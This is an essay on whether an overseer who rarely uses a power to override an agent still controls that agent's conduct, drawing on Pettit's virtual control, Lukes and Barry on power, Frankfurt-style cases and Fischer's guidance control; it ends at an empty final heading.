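# Whether a rarely used power to override an agent counts as control over its conduct

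## What does it mean to hold a power to override and seldom use it?

An override power is the ability to stop, reverse or replace what another agent does. Editors have this power over reporters, operators have it over machines, and a legislature may have it over the agencies it creates. Many overseers seldom use it, and philosophers and political scientists disagree about whether they still control the agent's conduct. Some hold that an overseer who never steps in may still have control, because the agent does only what she is willing to allow. Others hold that control is something a person does, so an overseer who does nothing has at most the means of controlling.

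Four cases carry most of the argument.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of an editor who reads a reporter's story and prints it unchanged. She would have cut it or sent it back if it had been libellous or muddled. Pettit calls her position "virtual control".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that is standard among republicans, the political thinkers for whom being free means having no master. In it, a slave-owner has the legal right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, but he mostly leaves them alone.

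Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, imagines a neurosurgeon, Black, who secretly leaves a device in Jones's brain while removing a tumour. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for Carter, a computer will use the device to make him decide on Reagan and vote accordingly. Jones decides on Reagan by himself, so the computer only monitors him. Fischer adapted the case from an example that Frankfurt (1969) used in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* to argue that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided.

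In the last case, a person sits at a screen and watches an automated system, with a button that stops it. She has had the job for months, and the system has not needed stopping.

### Holding a power and exercising it

All four overseers have a power that they are not exercising. In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) treats power as a capacity that its holder may never exercise and may never need to. In the first edition, in 1974, he had defined power by what happens when A exercises it over B, but he came to think this was a mistake.

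The mistake is easy to make because researchers can count exercises of power. Lukes points out that the political scientist Robert Dahl described power in two ways in a single 1957 article, as A's capacity to get B to do what B would not otherwise do and as A's successful attempt to get B to do it. When Dahl went on to study who ran New Haven, he used successful attempts. For each decision he recorded who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed someone else's proposal and whose proposals had failed, and he ranked people by their share of successes. Black would score zero by this method because he has vetoed and proposed nothing, although he has settled how Jones will vote. Dahl was attacking the picture of an American elite drawn by the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who had thought that whether people in pivotal positions made decisions mattered less than the fact that they held those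 positions.

If power is a capacity, it would help to have a way to measure how much of it an idle overseer has. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses two useful terms from the political theorist Brian Barry, though it objects to some of what others have done with them. Barry defines your luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and your decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. Suppose a reporter, left to himself, writes what the editor wants nineteen times in twenty, and she can always correct the other story. Her luck is 0.95 and her decisiveness is 0.05, which makes her power look very small. If the paper replaces him with someone who gets it right half the time, her luck drops to 0.5 and her decisiveness rises to 0.5, although she can do exactly what she could do before.

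The overseer's power has stayed constant, since for Barry it depends on how much opposition she could overcome if she met it. Keith Dowding took the idea further and built this constancy into his definition of power, which is how likely an actor is to get what she wants if she acts, when everyone else's preferences vary and the rest of the world is held fixed. An overseer's power therefore depends mostly on what would happen in situations that do not arise, so watching her reveals little about it.

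### Influence and control

Some powers to affect an agent are not powers to control it. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) on Pettit's theory of democracy describes a man who is not a police officer but stands in the road waving his arms. He distracts the drivers and changes how they drive, but he does not control the traffic because the drivers do not take his signals to have any meaning or authority.

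Pettit uses the example of a thermostat. If it switched the heating on and off at random, it would affect the temperature all day without controlling it, because the room would be no more likely to reach the temperature set on the dial. Control requires both a standard and an influence that reliably moves the result towards it.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reach a similar view through cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. The reliability condition rules out a thermostat that acts at random. The condition about foregone conclusions rules out a person whose goal is for the sun to rise, since she has no control over the sunrise even though her goal is met every morning.

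An overseer whose agent behaves well, but who could not have stopped it, is in the same position as the person who wants the sunrise. The editor is in a different position because the story might have been bad and she could have fixed it. But Chin and colleagues also write that "being in control is an active state", one that requires somebody or something to be performing actions. This appears to contradict Pettit (2024), who allows in a lecture handout on democracy that citizens can control what their government does "on an active or standby basis".

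On a mild day, a room with a working thermostat may stay at 20 degrees without the boiler ever firing. Most people would still say that the thermostat controls the temperature, because it keeps taking readings and would fire the boiler if they dropped. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The thermostat senses and decides all day, and each time it decides to leave things alone. The editor who reads the copy does the same. If the thermostat's sensor failed, the room would be just as comfortable, but nothing would be controlling its temperature. So standby control may be active enough to satisfy the definition, provided that whoever holds the power to override keeps monitoring the agent.

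### Four things the word "control" may claim

Somebody who says that an overseer controls an agent may have any of these in mind:

1. Had the agent's conduct gone wrong, the overseer would have corrected it.
2. The agent behaves differently because the overseer holds the power.
3. The agent is unfree.
4. The overseer is answerable for the result.

People slide between them, and arguments about unused powers often go wrong at that point. Each can hold where another fails.

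Black's device is an ideal example of correction, because the vote goes to Reagan whatever Jones leans towards. Yet it makes no difference to how Jones behaves, since he does not know about it and it never acts. As Frankfurt remarks of his own version, everything happens just as it would have happened without Black. Black is answerable for the operation, but not clearly for the vote. Frankfurt concludes that Jones bears exactly the responsibility he would have borne had Black not been there. Black could still share that responsibility, but it is hard to see why he would, since nothing he did helped bring the vote about.

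An overseer can also influence an agent without correcting it. Suppose the editor has stopped reading and now approves everything, but the reporter doesn't know. He still checks his quotations because he thinks she might correct them. Her power changes what he writes, but any errors he misses go into print.

The slave-owner example shows that a person can be unfree even if no one stands ready to correct his conduct. This master does not watch his slaves and has no particular wishes about how they spend the day, so he has no standard to hold them to. He might start whipping them on a whim, which makes him more like the random thermostat than the working one. Republicans hold that the slaves are still unfree. Anyone who takes freedom to be the absence of interference has to say that the slaves have a good deal of it, which some people find hard to accept. The reporter is supervised far more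 closely than the slaves, but hardly anyone would call him unfree, since he can argue with the editor or resign.

*Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012) is a written dialogue about whether power always belongs to someone. Lukes would tie power most closely to answerability. He argues that we say who has power partly to assign responsibility for outcomes, including those that follow from doing nothing. His examples include city officials who could do something about a lack of decent housing for the poor but do not, perhaps because they fail to see it as a problem. Hayward answers that no one is responsible in this way for many serious constraints on people's freedom, and that these constraints still deserve criticism as relations of power.

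On Lukes's account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have made a difference by acting otherwise. The editor who let a libel through meets this condition, but the person at the screen may not. Her employer can name her as responsible for the system even if it acts faster than she can read. She will then be blamed for results she could not have corrected, although by Lukes's test she should not be. The claim about unfreedom is also hard to apply to her case, because it is unclear what freedom a parcel-sorting machine has that a stop button could take away.

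### What a low rate of intervention leaves open

The obvious evidence to consult is how often the overseer steps in. Say that a reviewer reverses two decisions in every thousand. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong by her lights, *d* the chance that she notices a wrong one, and *a* the chance that she acts on what she has noticed. If she never intervenes by mistake, her rate of intervention is

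*r* = *e* × *d* × *a*

An override rate of 0.002 could come from an agent that errs twice in a thousand decisions and a reviewer who notices every error (*e* = 0.002, *d* = *a* = 1), or from an agent that errs in one decision out of five and a reviewer who notices one error in a hundred (*e* = 0.2, *d* = 0.01, *a* = 1). The claim about correction concerns *d* × *a*, which is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The claim about influence depends on the share of decisions that would be wrong if the agent faced no override, which is not in the equation. The value of *r* has no bearing on whether the agent is unfree or the overseer is answerable.

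Even when the agent behaves well, its reasons stay hidden. Frankfurt imagines several men who each decide to do something and then hear that they will suffer a terrible penalty unless they do it. One panics, forgets his decision and acts out of terror alone. Another takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but acts on his original reasons. Both do what the threat demands, so neither is punished. Frankfurt concedes that it would be very difficult for anyone to know which motive a man had acted on, or whether he had acted on both. Comparing the terrified man's conduct with and without the threat would not reveal his fear either, because he had already made up his mind and would presumably have done the same thing if no one had threatened him.

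The same ambiguity arises in institutions. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran challenged the belief that Congress had lost control of American regulatory agencies. Proponents of that belief noted that Congress rarely held oversight hearings and paid little attention to appointments and budgets. Weingast and Moran replied that an effective threat would produce the same record, because the better the "club behind the door" works, the less often Congress has to use it. They did not treat the rarity of hearings as proof of control either, so they examined whether one agency's choice of cases followed the preferences of the senators who oversaw it.

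An overseer may also seldom override an agent because the two agree, which in Barry's terms makes the overseer lucky. Dowding says this of capitalists in a capitalist democracy, who often get what they want from politicians without acting, though he grants that the politicians may also be afraid of what business would do. Lukes and Haglund object that when outcomes match one party's interests year after year, luck alone is not a plausible explanation, and one should ask what keeps producing the match. The objection also applies to small cases. An editor who hires only people who think as she does will seldom need to change their copy, and it would be odd to call that luck.

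In a 2025 preface published by the magazine Circus Bazaar, Lukes describes domination as a potential that is at work even when dormant, but adds that it may secure compliance only if the powerful use coercion or force from time to time. If he is right, a long period without intervention could weaken the fear that had made intervention unnecessary. This can apply only to agents who know and care about the power, so it doesn't apply to Jones.

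An overseer who has stopped checking and a careful overseer whose agent makes no mistakes will have the same record, because neither overrides anything. Until something goes wrong, nobody has reason to ask why, and more months without an override will not show which kind of overseer she is. Someone could insert a known error into the work and see whether she catches it. This measures *d* directly, but it does not show why the agent behaves as it does.

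## Why does Philip Pettit say that an editor who changes nothing still controls the text?

Pettit thinks that a careful editor who changes nothing still controls the text, but that an editor who has stopped reading does not. He explained why in 2006 by contrasting an author's control with an editor's.

An author has active control. He tries some words and changes them until they express what he wants. He would still have active control if he dictated to an assistant who wrote in his name. An editor has virtual control. She lets another agent produce the text but is disposed to amend it if it is unsatisfactory. Pettit has used the same roles to describe citizens, who are something like authors when they vote and something like editors when they contest government decisions.

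The third condition concerns what the editor would do, so she can meet it even on a day when every story is clean, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody has dropped it. That is why Pettit counts virtual control as control "whether activated or not". If she had control only while she was using it, a reporter could, oddly, deprive her of it by writing a clean story, even though she read that story as carefully as a libellous one.

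Pettit also holds that the editor shares responsibility for a text she leaves unedited, because she read it, could have changed it, and it went to press only with her approval. She is more responsible if she rewrites part of it, since some of the words are then hers. She is also more responsible if the reporter leaves out an allegation because he expects her to strike it, since her position has then affected the text. But she can have virtual control without intervening or inhibiting him, even if he never thinks about her and never needs correcting.

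### Self-interest on standby

Pettit had already used the idea in a 1995 paper about economics, without the example of the editor. Economists often explain what people do outside markets, such as voting or helping friends, by self-interest, yet people doing these things do not seem to be thinking about their own advantage. Pettit restates this problem and his solution in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000). One possible answer is that people pursue their own interests unconsciously, and he quotes the economist Gary Becker coming close to this view. Pettit finds it about as plausible as classical Freudianism.

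Pettit suggests that self-interest is usually on standby. Most of the time people follow custom and habit, as when they do a friend a routine favour or vote in an election. But some signals alert them that their interests may be at stake. They may be in an unfamiliar situation, or one of a kind that has harmed their interests before, or they may notice that people like themselves are doing better. They then stop to consider what they personally stand to lose, and they usually act on the result. The threshold varies from person to person, and some people will sacrifice themselves anyway.

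Pettit argues that a standby cause explains what he calls the resilience of a pattern of behaviour. He grants that it doesn't explain why the pattern began or why it has continued, which is what people usually want to know. He imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. Nothing pushes the ball off course, so the posts never act on it. They don't explain why it started rolling, or why it is still rolling straight a minute later. But they are the reason it would have kept more or less to its line if something had pushed it.

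A pattern's resilience depends on how many different disturbances it would survive, including disturbances that never come. A resilient pattern doesn't necessarily last longer than a less resilient one: an unprotected ball on a still day may roll straight for longer than a protected one in a gale.

Pettit finds the same thought in the philosopher David Lewis, who studied conventions such as driving on the right. Drivers mostly keep right out of habit. Lewis remarked that if such a habit stopped serving a person's desires, it would at once be "overridden and corrected by conscious reasoning". On Pettit's reading, Lewis explained why the convention is hard to dislodge but left open how it began and what keeps drivers to it day to day.

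Today's story contains no libel because the reporter was careful. If he had been careless, the paper would still have contained no libel, because the editor would have removed it. People who credit her with the quality of a story she merely passed confuse what she would have done with what made the story good.

In *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, Hindriks (2021) doubts that self-interest is inactive in Pettit's cases. Pettit suggests that American slaveholders may have acted from habit or religious ideology, while their economic interests made slavery resilient when critics attacked it. Hindriks replies that slaves were cheap labour bought on a market, which suggests that self-interest influenced slaveholders from the start. He makes the same point about a golfer who thinks of leaving her club when the fees go up and then remembers how useful it is for meeting professional contacts.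 People often compare fees before they join a golf club.

Hindriks also rejects the assumption that only one motive can drive behaviour at a time. Drawing on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, he points out that people often conform to a new norm because they fear sanctions and only later come to think it legitimate, so both motives may operate together. In *The virtual reality of the invisible hand*, Tieffenbach (2016) thinks Pettit's model sheds light on "invisible-hand" explanations, which derive social patterns from people looking after themselves, but she doubts that it reconciles the economist's picture of the mind with the ordinary one.

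These criticisms are about whether a particular cause was on standby. They don't undermine the example of the ball and the posts, since a cause that really was idle could still make a pattern resilient. Idleness is easier to check in an editor's case, because comparing the draft with the printed page shows whether she changed anything. But the comparison doesn't show whether the reporter had her in mind as he wrote, so a version of Hindriks's doubt applies to her too.

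Pettit's later account also has to deal with a difference between the two cases. In the 1995 case, the habit and the self-interest belonged to one person, who would more or less automatically notice a harmful habit because it hurt them. A libel, however, does not hurt the editor until the lawyers write to her. When one person does the work and another stands ready to correct it, the second person has to monitor the work, as the thermostat monitors temperature.

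### Two writers and one editor

Suppose that two writers, Ames and Bell, each file 100 reports. Ten of Ames's are below standard and none of Bell's are. Their editor reads every report and rejects the bad ones, so she intervenes ten times with Ames and never with Bell. But she guarantees readers that neither writer's bad reports will get into print. If Bell had filed any, the editor would have rejected those too.

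Readers do have better evidence for the guarantee in Ames's case, because they can look at ten reports the editor rejected. But if she reads both writers' reports the same way, those rejections are also evidence of what she would do with a bad report from Bell.

Now take away the editor's standard and leave her all her authority. She might reject one report in ten at random. Or she might come to like whatever is in front of her, so that her idea of a good report follows the reports and she rejects nothing. The results would be roughly these:

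| What the editor does | Ames: rejected | Ames: bad reports printed | Bell: rejected | Bell: bad reports printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every bad report | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | about 10 | about 9 | about 10 | 0 |
| Rejects nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The random editor rejects ten of Ames's reports, as many as the good editor did. But about nine of the ninety she prints are bad, which is one in ten, the same proportion as Ames filed, so she has not improved the quality of what gets printed. The editor who likes everything gets exactly the same results with Bell as the good editor did, and differs from her only in how she handles Ames's bad reports.

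Even without the standard, either of these editors has the power to stop any report she chooses, and a writer whose living depends on getting into print might have reason to mind that. But her presence doesn't make any feature of the reports more secure, so she has no virtual control over them.

### Influence with a direction

Pettit made this requirement explicit in 2008, when he argued that influence is control only if it has a direction. IEET's essay on his theory of democracy gives a political example. Politicians may react to individual voters' demands without steering their decisions towards anything the public wants. The voters then influence the government without controlling it, as the random editor does with the paper.

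A government has millions of overseers who disagree, so it is harder to say what their standard is. Pettit (2012), in *Democratic control*, holds that people control the state if their influence on it is individualised, unconditioned and efficacious, and if it pushes the state in a direction they find acceptable. The direction has to be acceptable only to those who are willing to live with others on equal terms, so a citizen's failure to get special treatment does not show that the public lacks control.

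Influence is individualised if each citizen has a share in it, and Pettit would secure this by allowing individuals to contest what the government does. According to a Colorado State University (2025) handout for a lecture on democracy, citizens can ask only for a share because no one can control a government alone or reasonably expect everyone else to agree with them. Democracy therefore offers equal access to an adequate system of control. Influence is efficacious if it affects decisions, and to ensure that it does, Pettit wants to insulate the channels that carry it from private lobbies and the distorting effects of electoral pressure.

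Influence is unconditioned if it does not depend on the government's willingness to put up with it. Here Pettit relies on the character of the citizens, who must be inclined to resist. This condition is just as important when there is only one overseer. A reporter might have the password to the paper's website and be able to publish whatever he liked, but send his copy to the editor out of courtesy and accept her changes. Even if she corrected fifty of his mistakes in a year, her control would last only as long as his courtesy, and it would probably end over the story that he most wanted to publish and she most wanted to stop.

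Influence of this kind can also be on standby. In *Democracy*, Pettit (2024) lists both actual protest in the streets, the courts and the media and its "standby counterpart", a citizenry that is ready to protest against things the government might do. Citizens can also contest decisions through inspectorates or independent organisations that stand in for them, and these bodies may be active or on standby too. So a person can control conduct through an inspector who has so far had no reason to act. Her control then depends on the inspector being disposed to step in, and on her being disposed to object if the inspector does not.

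### An overseer with a list

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that control "must be generally reliable but need not always be successful". By this standard, an editor who misses one libel in two hundred can still be in control, though Pettit does not say how many she could miss before losing control.

Pettit specifies the range of circumstances in which control holds. He defines an agent as something that can bring about an effect robustly across variations in its surroundings, guided by its representation of them. He distinguishes two kinds of group that can do this. A plan-making group works out what to do in whatever situation it meets. His example is a local council that tries to reduce dangers to the public on the roads, in the schools and at the beach. A plan-taking group has a ready plan for each of a limited number of situations, and acts when it recognises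 one of them. His example is the life-savers the council hires, who know what to do if a rip carries a swimmer out to sea, a swimmer gets cramp in deep water, or the current is dragging someone towards sharp rocks.

In earlier work with Frank Lovett, Pettit had denied that a plan-taking team has a will of its own, because he assumed that a will must operate over an open range of circumstances. He now drops that assumption. The life-savers control what happens to swimmers, but only in the situations they have plans for. If a boat catches fire offshore, they may well improvise, but they would then be making a plan rather than just following one.

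Many overseers are more like the life-savers than the council. Suppose a newspaper's editors use a lawyer's list to check stories for libel, contempt of court and breach of copyright, and they stop every story that has one of these faults. Then a reporter files a story with invented sources. It has none of the listed faults, so they print it. The editors could reliably keep libel out of the paper but had no control over fabrication.

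A record without interventions does not show which faults the editors could correct. Bell's hundred clean reports might have been published under editors who could correct any fault, or under editors who could correct only three. Even Ames's ten rejections show only that the editors can correct the faults he commits. To say that someone has virtual control over an agent's conduct, one therefore has to specify which departures she would correct.

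### Does everyone with power and a preference have control?

Pettit's account may seem to count too many things as control. Suppose the paper's landlord likes short sentences and could get them by threatening to double the rent. If the paper happens to use short sentences anyway, it would be absurd to say that he controls its prose.

Pettit can agree that the landlord doesn't control sentence length, because the landlord isn't disposed to intervene. He probably doesn't read the paper, and he wouldn't quarrel with his tenants over a long sentence if he saw one. If he instead checked every issue and would send the threat the day a sentence ran over, it would no longer sound absurd to say that he controls how long the sentences are. The drawback of this reply is that we have to know what a person would do before we can say whether he has control, and people are often wrong about that even in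 their own case.

Saying that the editor controls the text is imprecise, because she controls only whether it meets her standard. Suppose the reporter could have written his story in fifty ways that she would have accepted. She ensured that the printed version was one of the fifty, but he chose which one. If her standard is low, she may control very little. The paper's lawyer may control whether the story is libellous, and all three can have some control over the same page.

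A harder case is a paper with two editors who apply the same standard and who each read everything and miss nothing. Removing either one would leave readers just as safe, so neither editor has control if control means providing a guarantee that would otherwise be missing. Under Pettit's definition, both have control because both are disposed to correct the text. This has some plausibility, since each does exactly what a sole editor would do. But if the paper hired a third and a fourth editor, it would have four people in control and be no better protected than it was with one. This seems to be a real drawback of defining control by a disposition, though perhaps not a large one.

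### Setting up a process and leaving it alone

Pettit also applies the idea of popular control to bodies that nobody is poised to correct. Responsive representatives do what people want because people can reward or punish them. Indicative representatives resemble the people they represent, so they can be expected to decide as those people would. A citizens' jury, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot, is indicative. Its members will not stand for re-election, so the public cannot reward or punish them that way. Pettit still counts this as popular control because, he argues, the people chose a lottery to reflect what they want and would have chosen another procedure if it did not.

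Once the jury is sitting, the people can do nothing to make it more likely to decide as they wish. They had some control earlier, when they chose a lottery over, say, letting the richest person decide. But that was control over which procedure to use, and it ended when the procedure began.

The resemblance between jury and public also doesn't seem to matter. A perverse public that wants the opposite of what it would choose for itself could appoint a body that reliably disagrees with it. This public would have as much control over the outcome as a normal one that appoints a body like itself. In both cases, the control comes from the public's power to choose a body whose decisions it can predict.

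Pettit's example of the ball and posts counts against his own claim about juries chosen by lot. Choosing a jury this way is like aiming a ball carefully before rolling it. The aim may explain why the ball starts straight, but there are no posts to bring it back if something knocks it off course. Similarly, an editor might hire a reporter because he shares her views, and then retire. His stories may please her for years, but she can't do anything if his views change.

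In the 2024 handout, Pettit distinguishes control over the constitution of government from control over its conduct. Citizens who can amend the constitution have what he calls "derived control" over whatever it sets up. That description also seems right in the jury case, provided nobody mistakes derived control for control over the verdict.

Whether the people keep any control depends largely on whether they can return to the procedure later. If they can abolish citizens' juries after a run of bad verdicts, they are on standby to intervene in the practice of using juries, but they still have no control over the verdict that this jury reaches on Friday. Similarly, the editor in the country could keep her subscription and the right to dismiss the reporter. She would then have some virtual control over his work from month to month, but none over tomorrow's story, because she will see it when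 everyone else does.

Pettit wants officials at bodies such as central banks and electoral commissions to be appointed rather than elected, because elections could give them motives that conflict with their jobs. Transparent procedures would be used to appoint qualified people, who would be given a suitable brief and be subject to suitable checks. The appointment and the brief are part of the set-up, so any continuing control the public has over what such a body does comes from the checks.

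### Are the editor and the author equally responsible?

The editor seems less responsible than the author for a text she leaves alone. A reporter may spend six months on an investigation that his editor reads in an hour and passes without a change. If it wins a prize, hardly anyone will give her half the credit. If the story turns out to be libellous, their shares of responsibility look closer to equal, perhaps because stopping libels is a large part of an editor's job, whereas nobody expects her to do the investigation.

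Pettit's account requires only that an editor who changes nothing has some responsibility for the text, not as much as she would have if she intervened. If intervening makes her more responsible, then responsibility comes in degrees, even though she had virtual control throughout. It is hard to deny that an editor has some responsibility for a story she read, understood and could have stopped.

The reporter is responsible for writing the story, and the editor for allowing it to be published. If he writes a libel, he has been careless even if she rejects it. If she passes it, she has failed at her own job too, but her failure does not excuse him. He cannot defend himself by saying that he relied on her to catch it, nor can she by saying that he is usually reliable.

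## If the overseer never steps in, does the agent act on its own?

Black's device in Jones's brain would make him vote for Reagan, acting before he could even decide to vote for Carter. When Jones decides on Reagan unprompted, he seems to be acting on his own, yet Black had made sure that Reagan would get the vote. Jones has less freedom than a reporter whose editor would cut a libel, because the reporter can still write it. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since 1969, mostly because they want to know whether Jones is responsible for what he does.

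### Frankfurt's argument

Frankfurt was attacking the principle of alternate possibilities, the view that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. Almost every philosopher accepted it at the time, including those who disagreed about most other questions of free will. Frankfurt thought the usual examples had misled them. A hypnotist who makes a man steal both causes the theft and leaves him unable to do anything else, so people can easily assume that the inability is what excuses him.

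Black removes Jones's alternatives without causing his vote, since he steps in only if Jones is about to decide the wrong way. Frankfurt lets the reader choose Black's method, which might be a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's nerves. Anyone who doubts that a threat removes Jones's alternatives can pick something stronger. A machine could also intervene, as in Fischer's voting example. Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, updates that example by making Black a loyal Democrat whose chip would ensure that Jones votes for Obama.

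The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If Black were not there, Jones would be responsible for his vote.
2. Black's presence leaves Jones unable to vote any other way.
3. Black's presence plays no part in explaining why Jones votes as he does.
4. Whatever plays no part in explaining an act makes no difference to the agent's responsibility for it.
5. So Jones is responsible for a vote he could not have avoided, and the principle of alternate possibilities is false.

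Some critics reject the second premise. Black needs a warning that Jones is about to decide the wrong way, and Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before one decision and never before the other. The critics reply that Jones might then have twitched differently, so he had an alternative. The course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call this the "flicker of freedom" response. Fischer answers that such flickers are too slight to ground anyone's responsibility. His answer is convincing about a twitch, which Jones can't help, but Frankfurt himself concedes that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or Black forces him, and Fischer's answer is less convincing about that larger alternative.

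### Sharks and a repaired railway line

Fischer defends the fourth premise as the "Irrelevance Principle". He uses the philosopher David Palmer's formulation, which says that if a fact is irrelevant to a correct causal explanation of a person's action, it is irrelevant to that person's moral responsibility.

The principle has counterexamples when stated so broadly. A man breaks a promise for personal gain. He knows this is wrong, but he would have done the same if he had thought it was fine. His knowledge doesn't explain why he broke the promise, yet it seems to make him more blameworthy.

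In another case, John is walking along a beach when he sees a child struggling in the water. He thinks he could easily save the child but can't be bothered, and the child drowns. He seems responsible for failing to save the child. In a second version, there are sharks in the water, unknown to John, that would have eaten him if he had jumped in. The sharks do nothing and have no influence on his decision to walk on. But John now seems responsible only for not trying, since he could not have saved the child.

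In Carolina Sartorio's example, a runaway train is heading toward a victim tied to the track. A man who wants the victim dead believes that a gap in the main line will derail the train first, so he flips a switch to send it along a side track that rejoins the main line further on. The train kills the victim. If the gap was there, the man is responsible for the death. But if someone had repaired the line without his knowing, the train would have killed the victim anyway, and Sartorio judges that the man is responsible for acting with a bad intention but not for the death. Her verdict seems less secure than the one about the sharks, because the man did send the train along the route it took to the victim.

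Fischer replies that "the issue of the person's moral responsibility" covers three different issues: how responsible someone is, what he is responsible for, and whether he is responsible for anything at all. The broken promise example concerns the first issue, and the shark and railway examples concern the second. Fischer therefore narrows the principle to the third: a fact that plays no part in explaining the action is irrelevant to whether the person is responsible to any degree for anything in the situation. None of the counterexamples refutes this version, since even John, whom sharks would have eaten if he had tried to help, is responsible for deciding not to.

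Frankfurt's argument, however, requires that Jones be responsible for his vote, and the narrowed principle implies only that he is responsible for something. Someone who thinks responsibility requires alternate possibilities can reply that Jones is responsible for voting for Reagan *on his own*. He could have avoided that, because if he hadn't chosen to vote for Reagan, Black would have forced him to. Fischer would call this another flicker, but the narrowed principle gives less help in dismissing flickers because it doesn't settle what Jones is responsible for.

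The sharks example also applies to overseers. Suppose a reporter hears an allegation against a minister and leaves it out of his story because he is too lazy to check it. Unknown to him, his editor is a friend of the minister and would have cut it. The reporter is responsible for not writing it up, but he does not seem responsible for the readers' ignorance, since they would not have learned of the allegation even if he had. So an editor who does nothing can change what a reporter is responsible for, even if he has never thought about her.

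Black doesn't seem to have this effect on Jones, and two cases by Alison McIntyre, which Fischer discusses in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), suggest why. In both, a forest ranger decides not to light a backfire that would stop an advancing fire. In the first case, his fuel tank has leaked and his matches are wet, so he would have failed if he had tried, and he does not seem responsible for the fire's advance. In the second, his equipment works, but opponents of fire prevention have hired a neurologist who would have changed his mind if he had seriously considered lighting the backfire. Here he would have succeeded if he had decided to light it and tried, and he does seem responsible.

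The minister's friend is like the wet matches, because she would have stopped the allegation after the reporter wrote it. Black is like the neurologist, because he would have changed the agent's mind. An override that would have blocked the result tends to relieve the agent of responsibility for it, whereas one that would only have changed the agent's mind tends not to.

### Interveners who would help

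Jones loses options because of Black, but an intervener who never acts can also add options. Levy uses interveners of this kind against Frankfurt in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, and Cova describes one of Levy's examples in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*. Jillian is a good swimmer with a pathological fear of deep water. She sees a child drowning and believes she could overcome her fear, but on her own she would panic. A kindly neurosurgeon has secretly put a chip in her brain, and if she decided to attempt the rescue, he would dampen her fear and she would succeed. Jillian doesn't try, and the child drowns.

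Jillian seems responsible for the child's death. Without the surgeon she would not have been responsible, because she could not have rescued the child. So the surgeon affects her responsibility without doing anything. Levy concludes that purely counterfactual conditions sometimes affect which capacities a person has. If a helper on standby can give Jillian a capacity, Frankfurt isn't entitled to assume that Black takes none away from Jones.

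Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna reply that Jillian gains no such capacity. Randolph Clarke accepts that she does, but denies that Jones therefore loses one. Cova suggests that the surgeon gives Jillian a new possibility rather than a new ability, as if she were carrying a potion that would suppress her phobia. Whether she failed to save the child or merely failed to try depends on whether a rescue was possible for her, while what Jones did is enough to settle whether he voted for Reagan.

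Cova's answer also accounts for the sharks case, where the sharks take away the same possibility that the surgeon supplies. It won't persuade someone who already thinks that responsibility for an act requires alternatives, since they will say that the possibilities Black removes are the ones that matter. But Jillian's case gives no one a new reason to hold that view.

Cova's second reply drops the comparison between Jones and a Jones whom Black isn't watching. The first premise of Frankfurt's argument starts from that comparison, and Levy attacks the step from one Jones to the other. That step is unnecessary if people judge Jones responsible just by considering his own case. To test whether they do, Cova gave 200 people a story about a security guard who decides on his own to steal a car, at the moment when a device in his brain would otherwise have made him decide to. Of the 179 who agreed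 that the guard could not have done anything else, 163 held him responsible. So did 89% of those who said they had not compared his case with one without the device.

The story differs from Frankfurt's in that the device sends its impulses at midnight whatever the guard decides, whereas Black never intervenes. The impulses have no effect because the guard has already decided. The survey also can't settle whether the majority is right. The philosophy paper *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* holds that people persuaded by Frankfurt's story have fallen for a bad argument, although its author agrees with Frankfurt that determinism does not rule out responsibility.

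### Two kinds of control at the wheel

Fischer thinks Jones does control his vote, in one sense. He explains this with a car. A driver turns the wheel right and the car goes right. Unknown to him, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right even if he had turned the wheel left. In Fischer's terms, the driver has guidance control because he actually steers the car, but he lacks regulative control, which would require the power to steer it somewhere else. As Fischer puts it, "I control the car, but I do not have control over the car". He argues that responsibility requires only guidance control, so Jones can be responsible for a vote he could not have cast differently.

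An agent has guidance control of an action if it comes from his own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". The mechanism is whatever process actually led to the action, which for Jones is ordinary deliberation. The test is whether, if Jones had good reasons to vote for Carter, ordinary deliberation would ever lead him to recognise such a reason and act on it. The device plays no part in the test, because it would have replaced his deliberation with something else. In the shark example, John fails a further test that Fischer applies to results in the outside world, because the sharks in the water meant that the child's fate did not depend on how John moved.

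Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain why the mechanism must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. If someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 would see that $5 million was too much to pay but not that $6 million was, something is wrong with him, and he may not be responsible for buying the ticket. They also describe Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. Tony seems to pass Fischer's test, but it is hard to blame him for slapping you if he cannot see the one reason not to. Todd and Tognazzini suggest that the test should also require an agent to be able to recognise the reasons he actually has. Jones could pass that test too. Accounts of meaningful human control over automated systems have since adopted the idea that an agent's conduct should respond to reasons.

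Fischer offers another version of the car example in which the steering works but a driving instructor has a second set of controls. The learner turns right, and the instructor would have taken the car right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else. The learner has guidance control without regulative control. Fischer doesn't dwell on the instructor, but if the instructor's controls can overrule the learner's, he seems to have regulative control, because he could have sent the car elsewhere even though he isn't steering it.

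### The driver who never touches the controls

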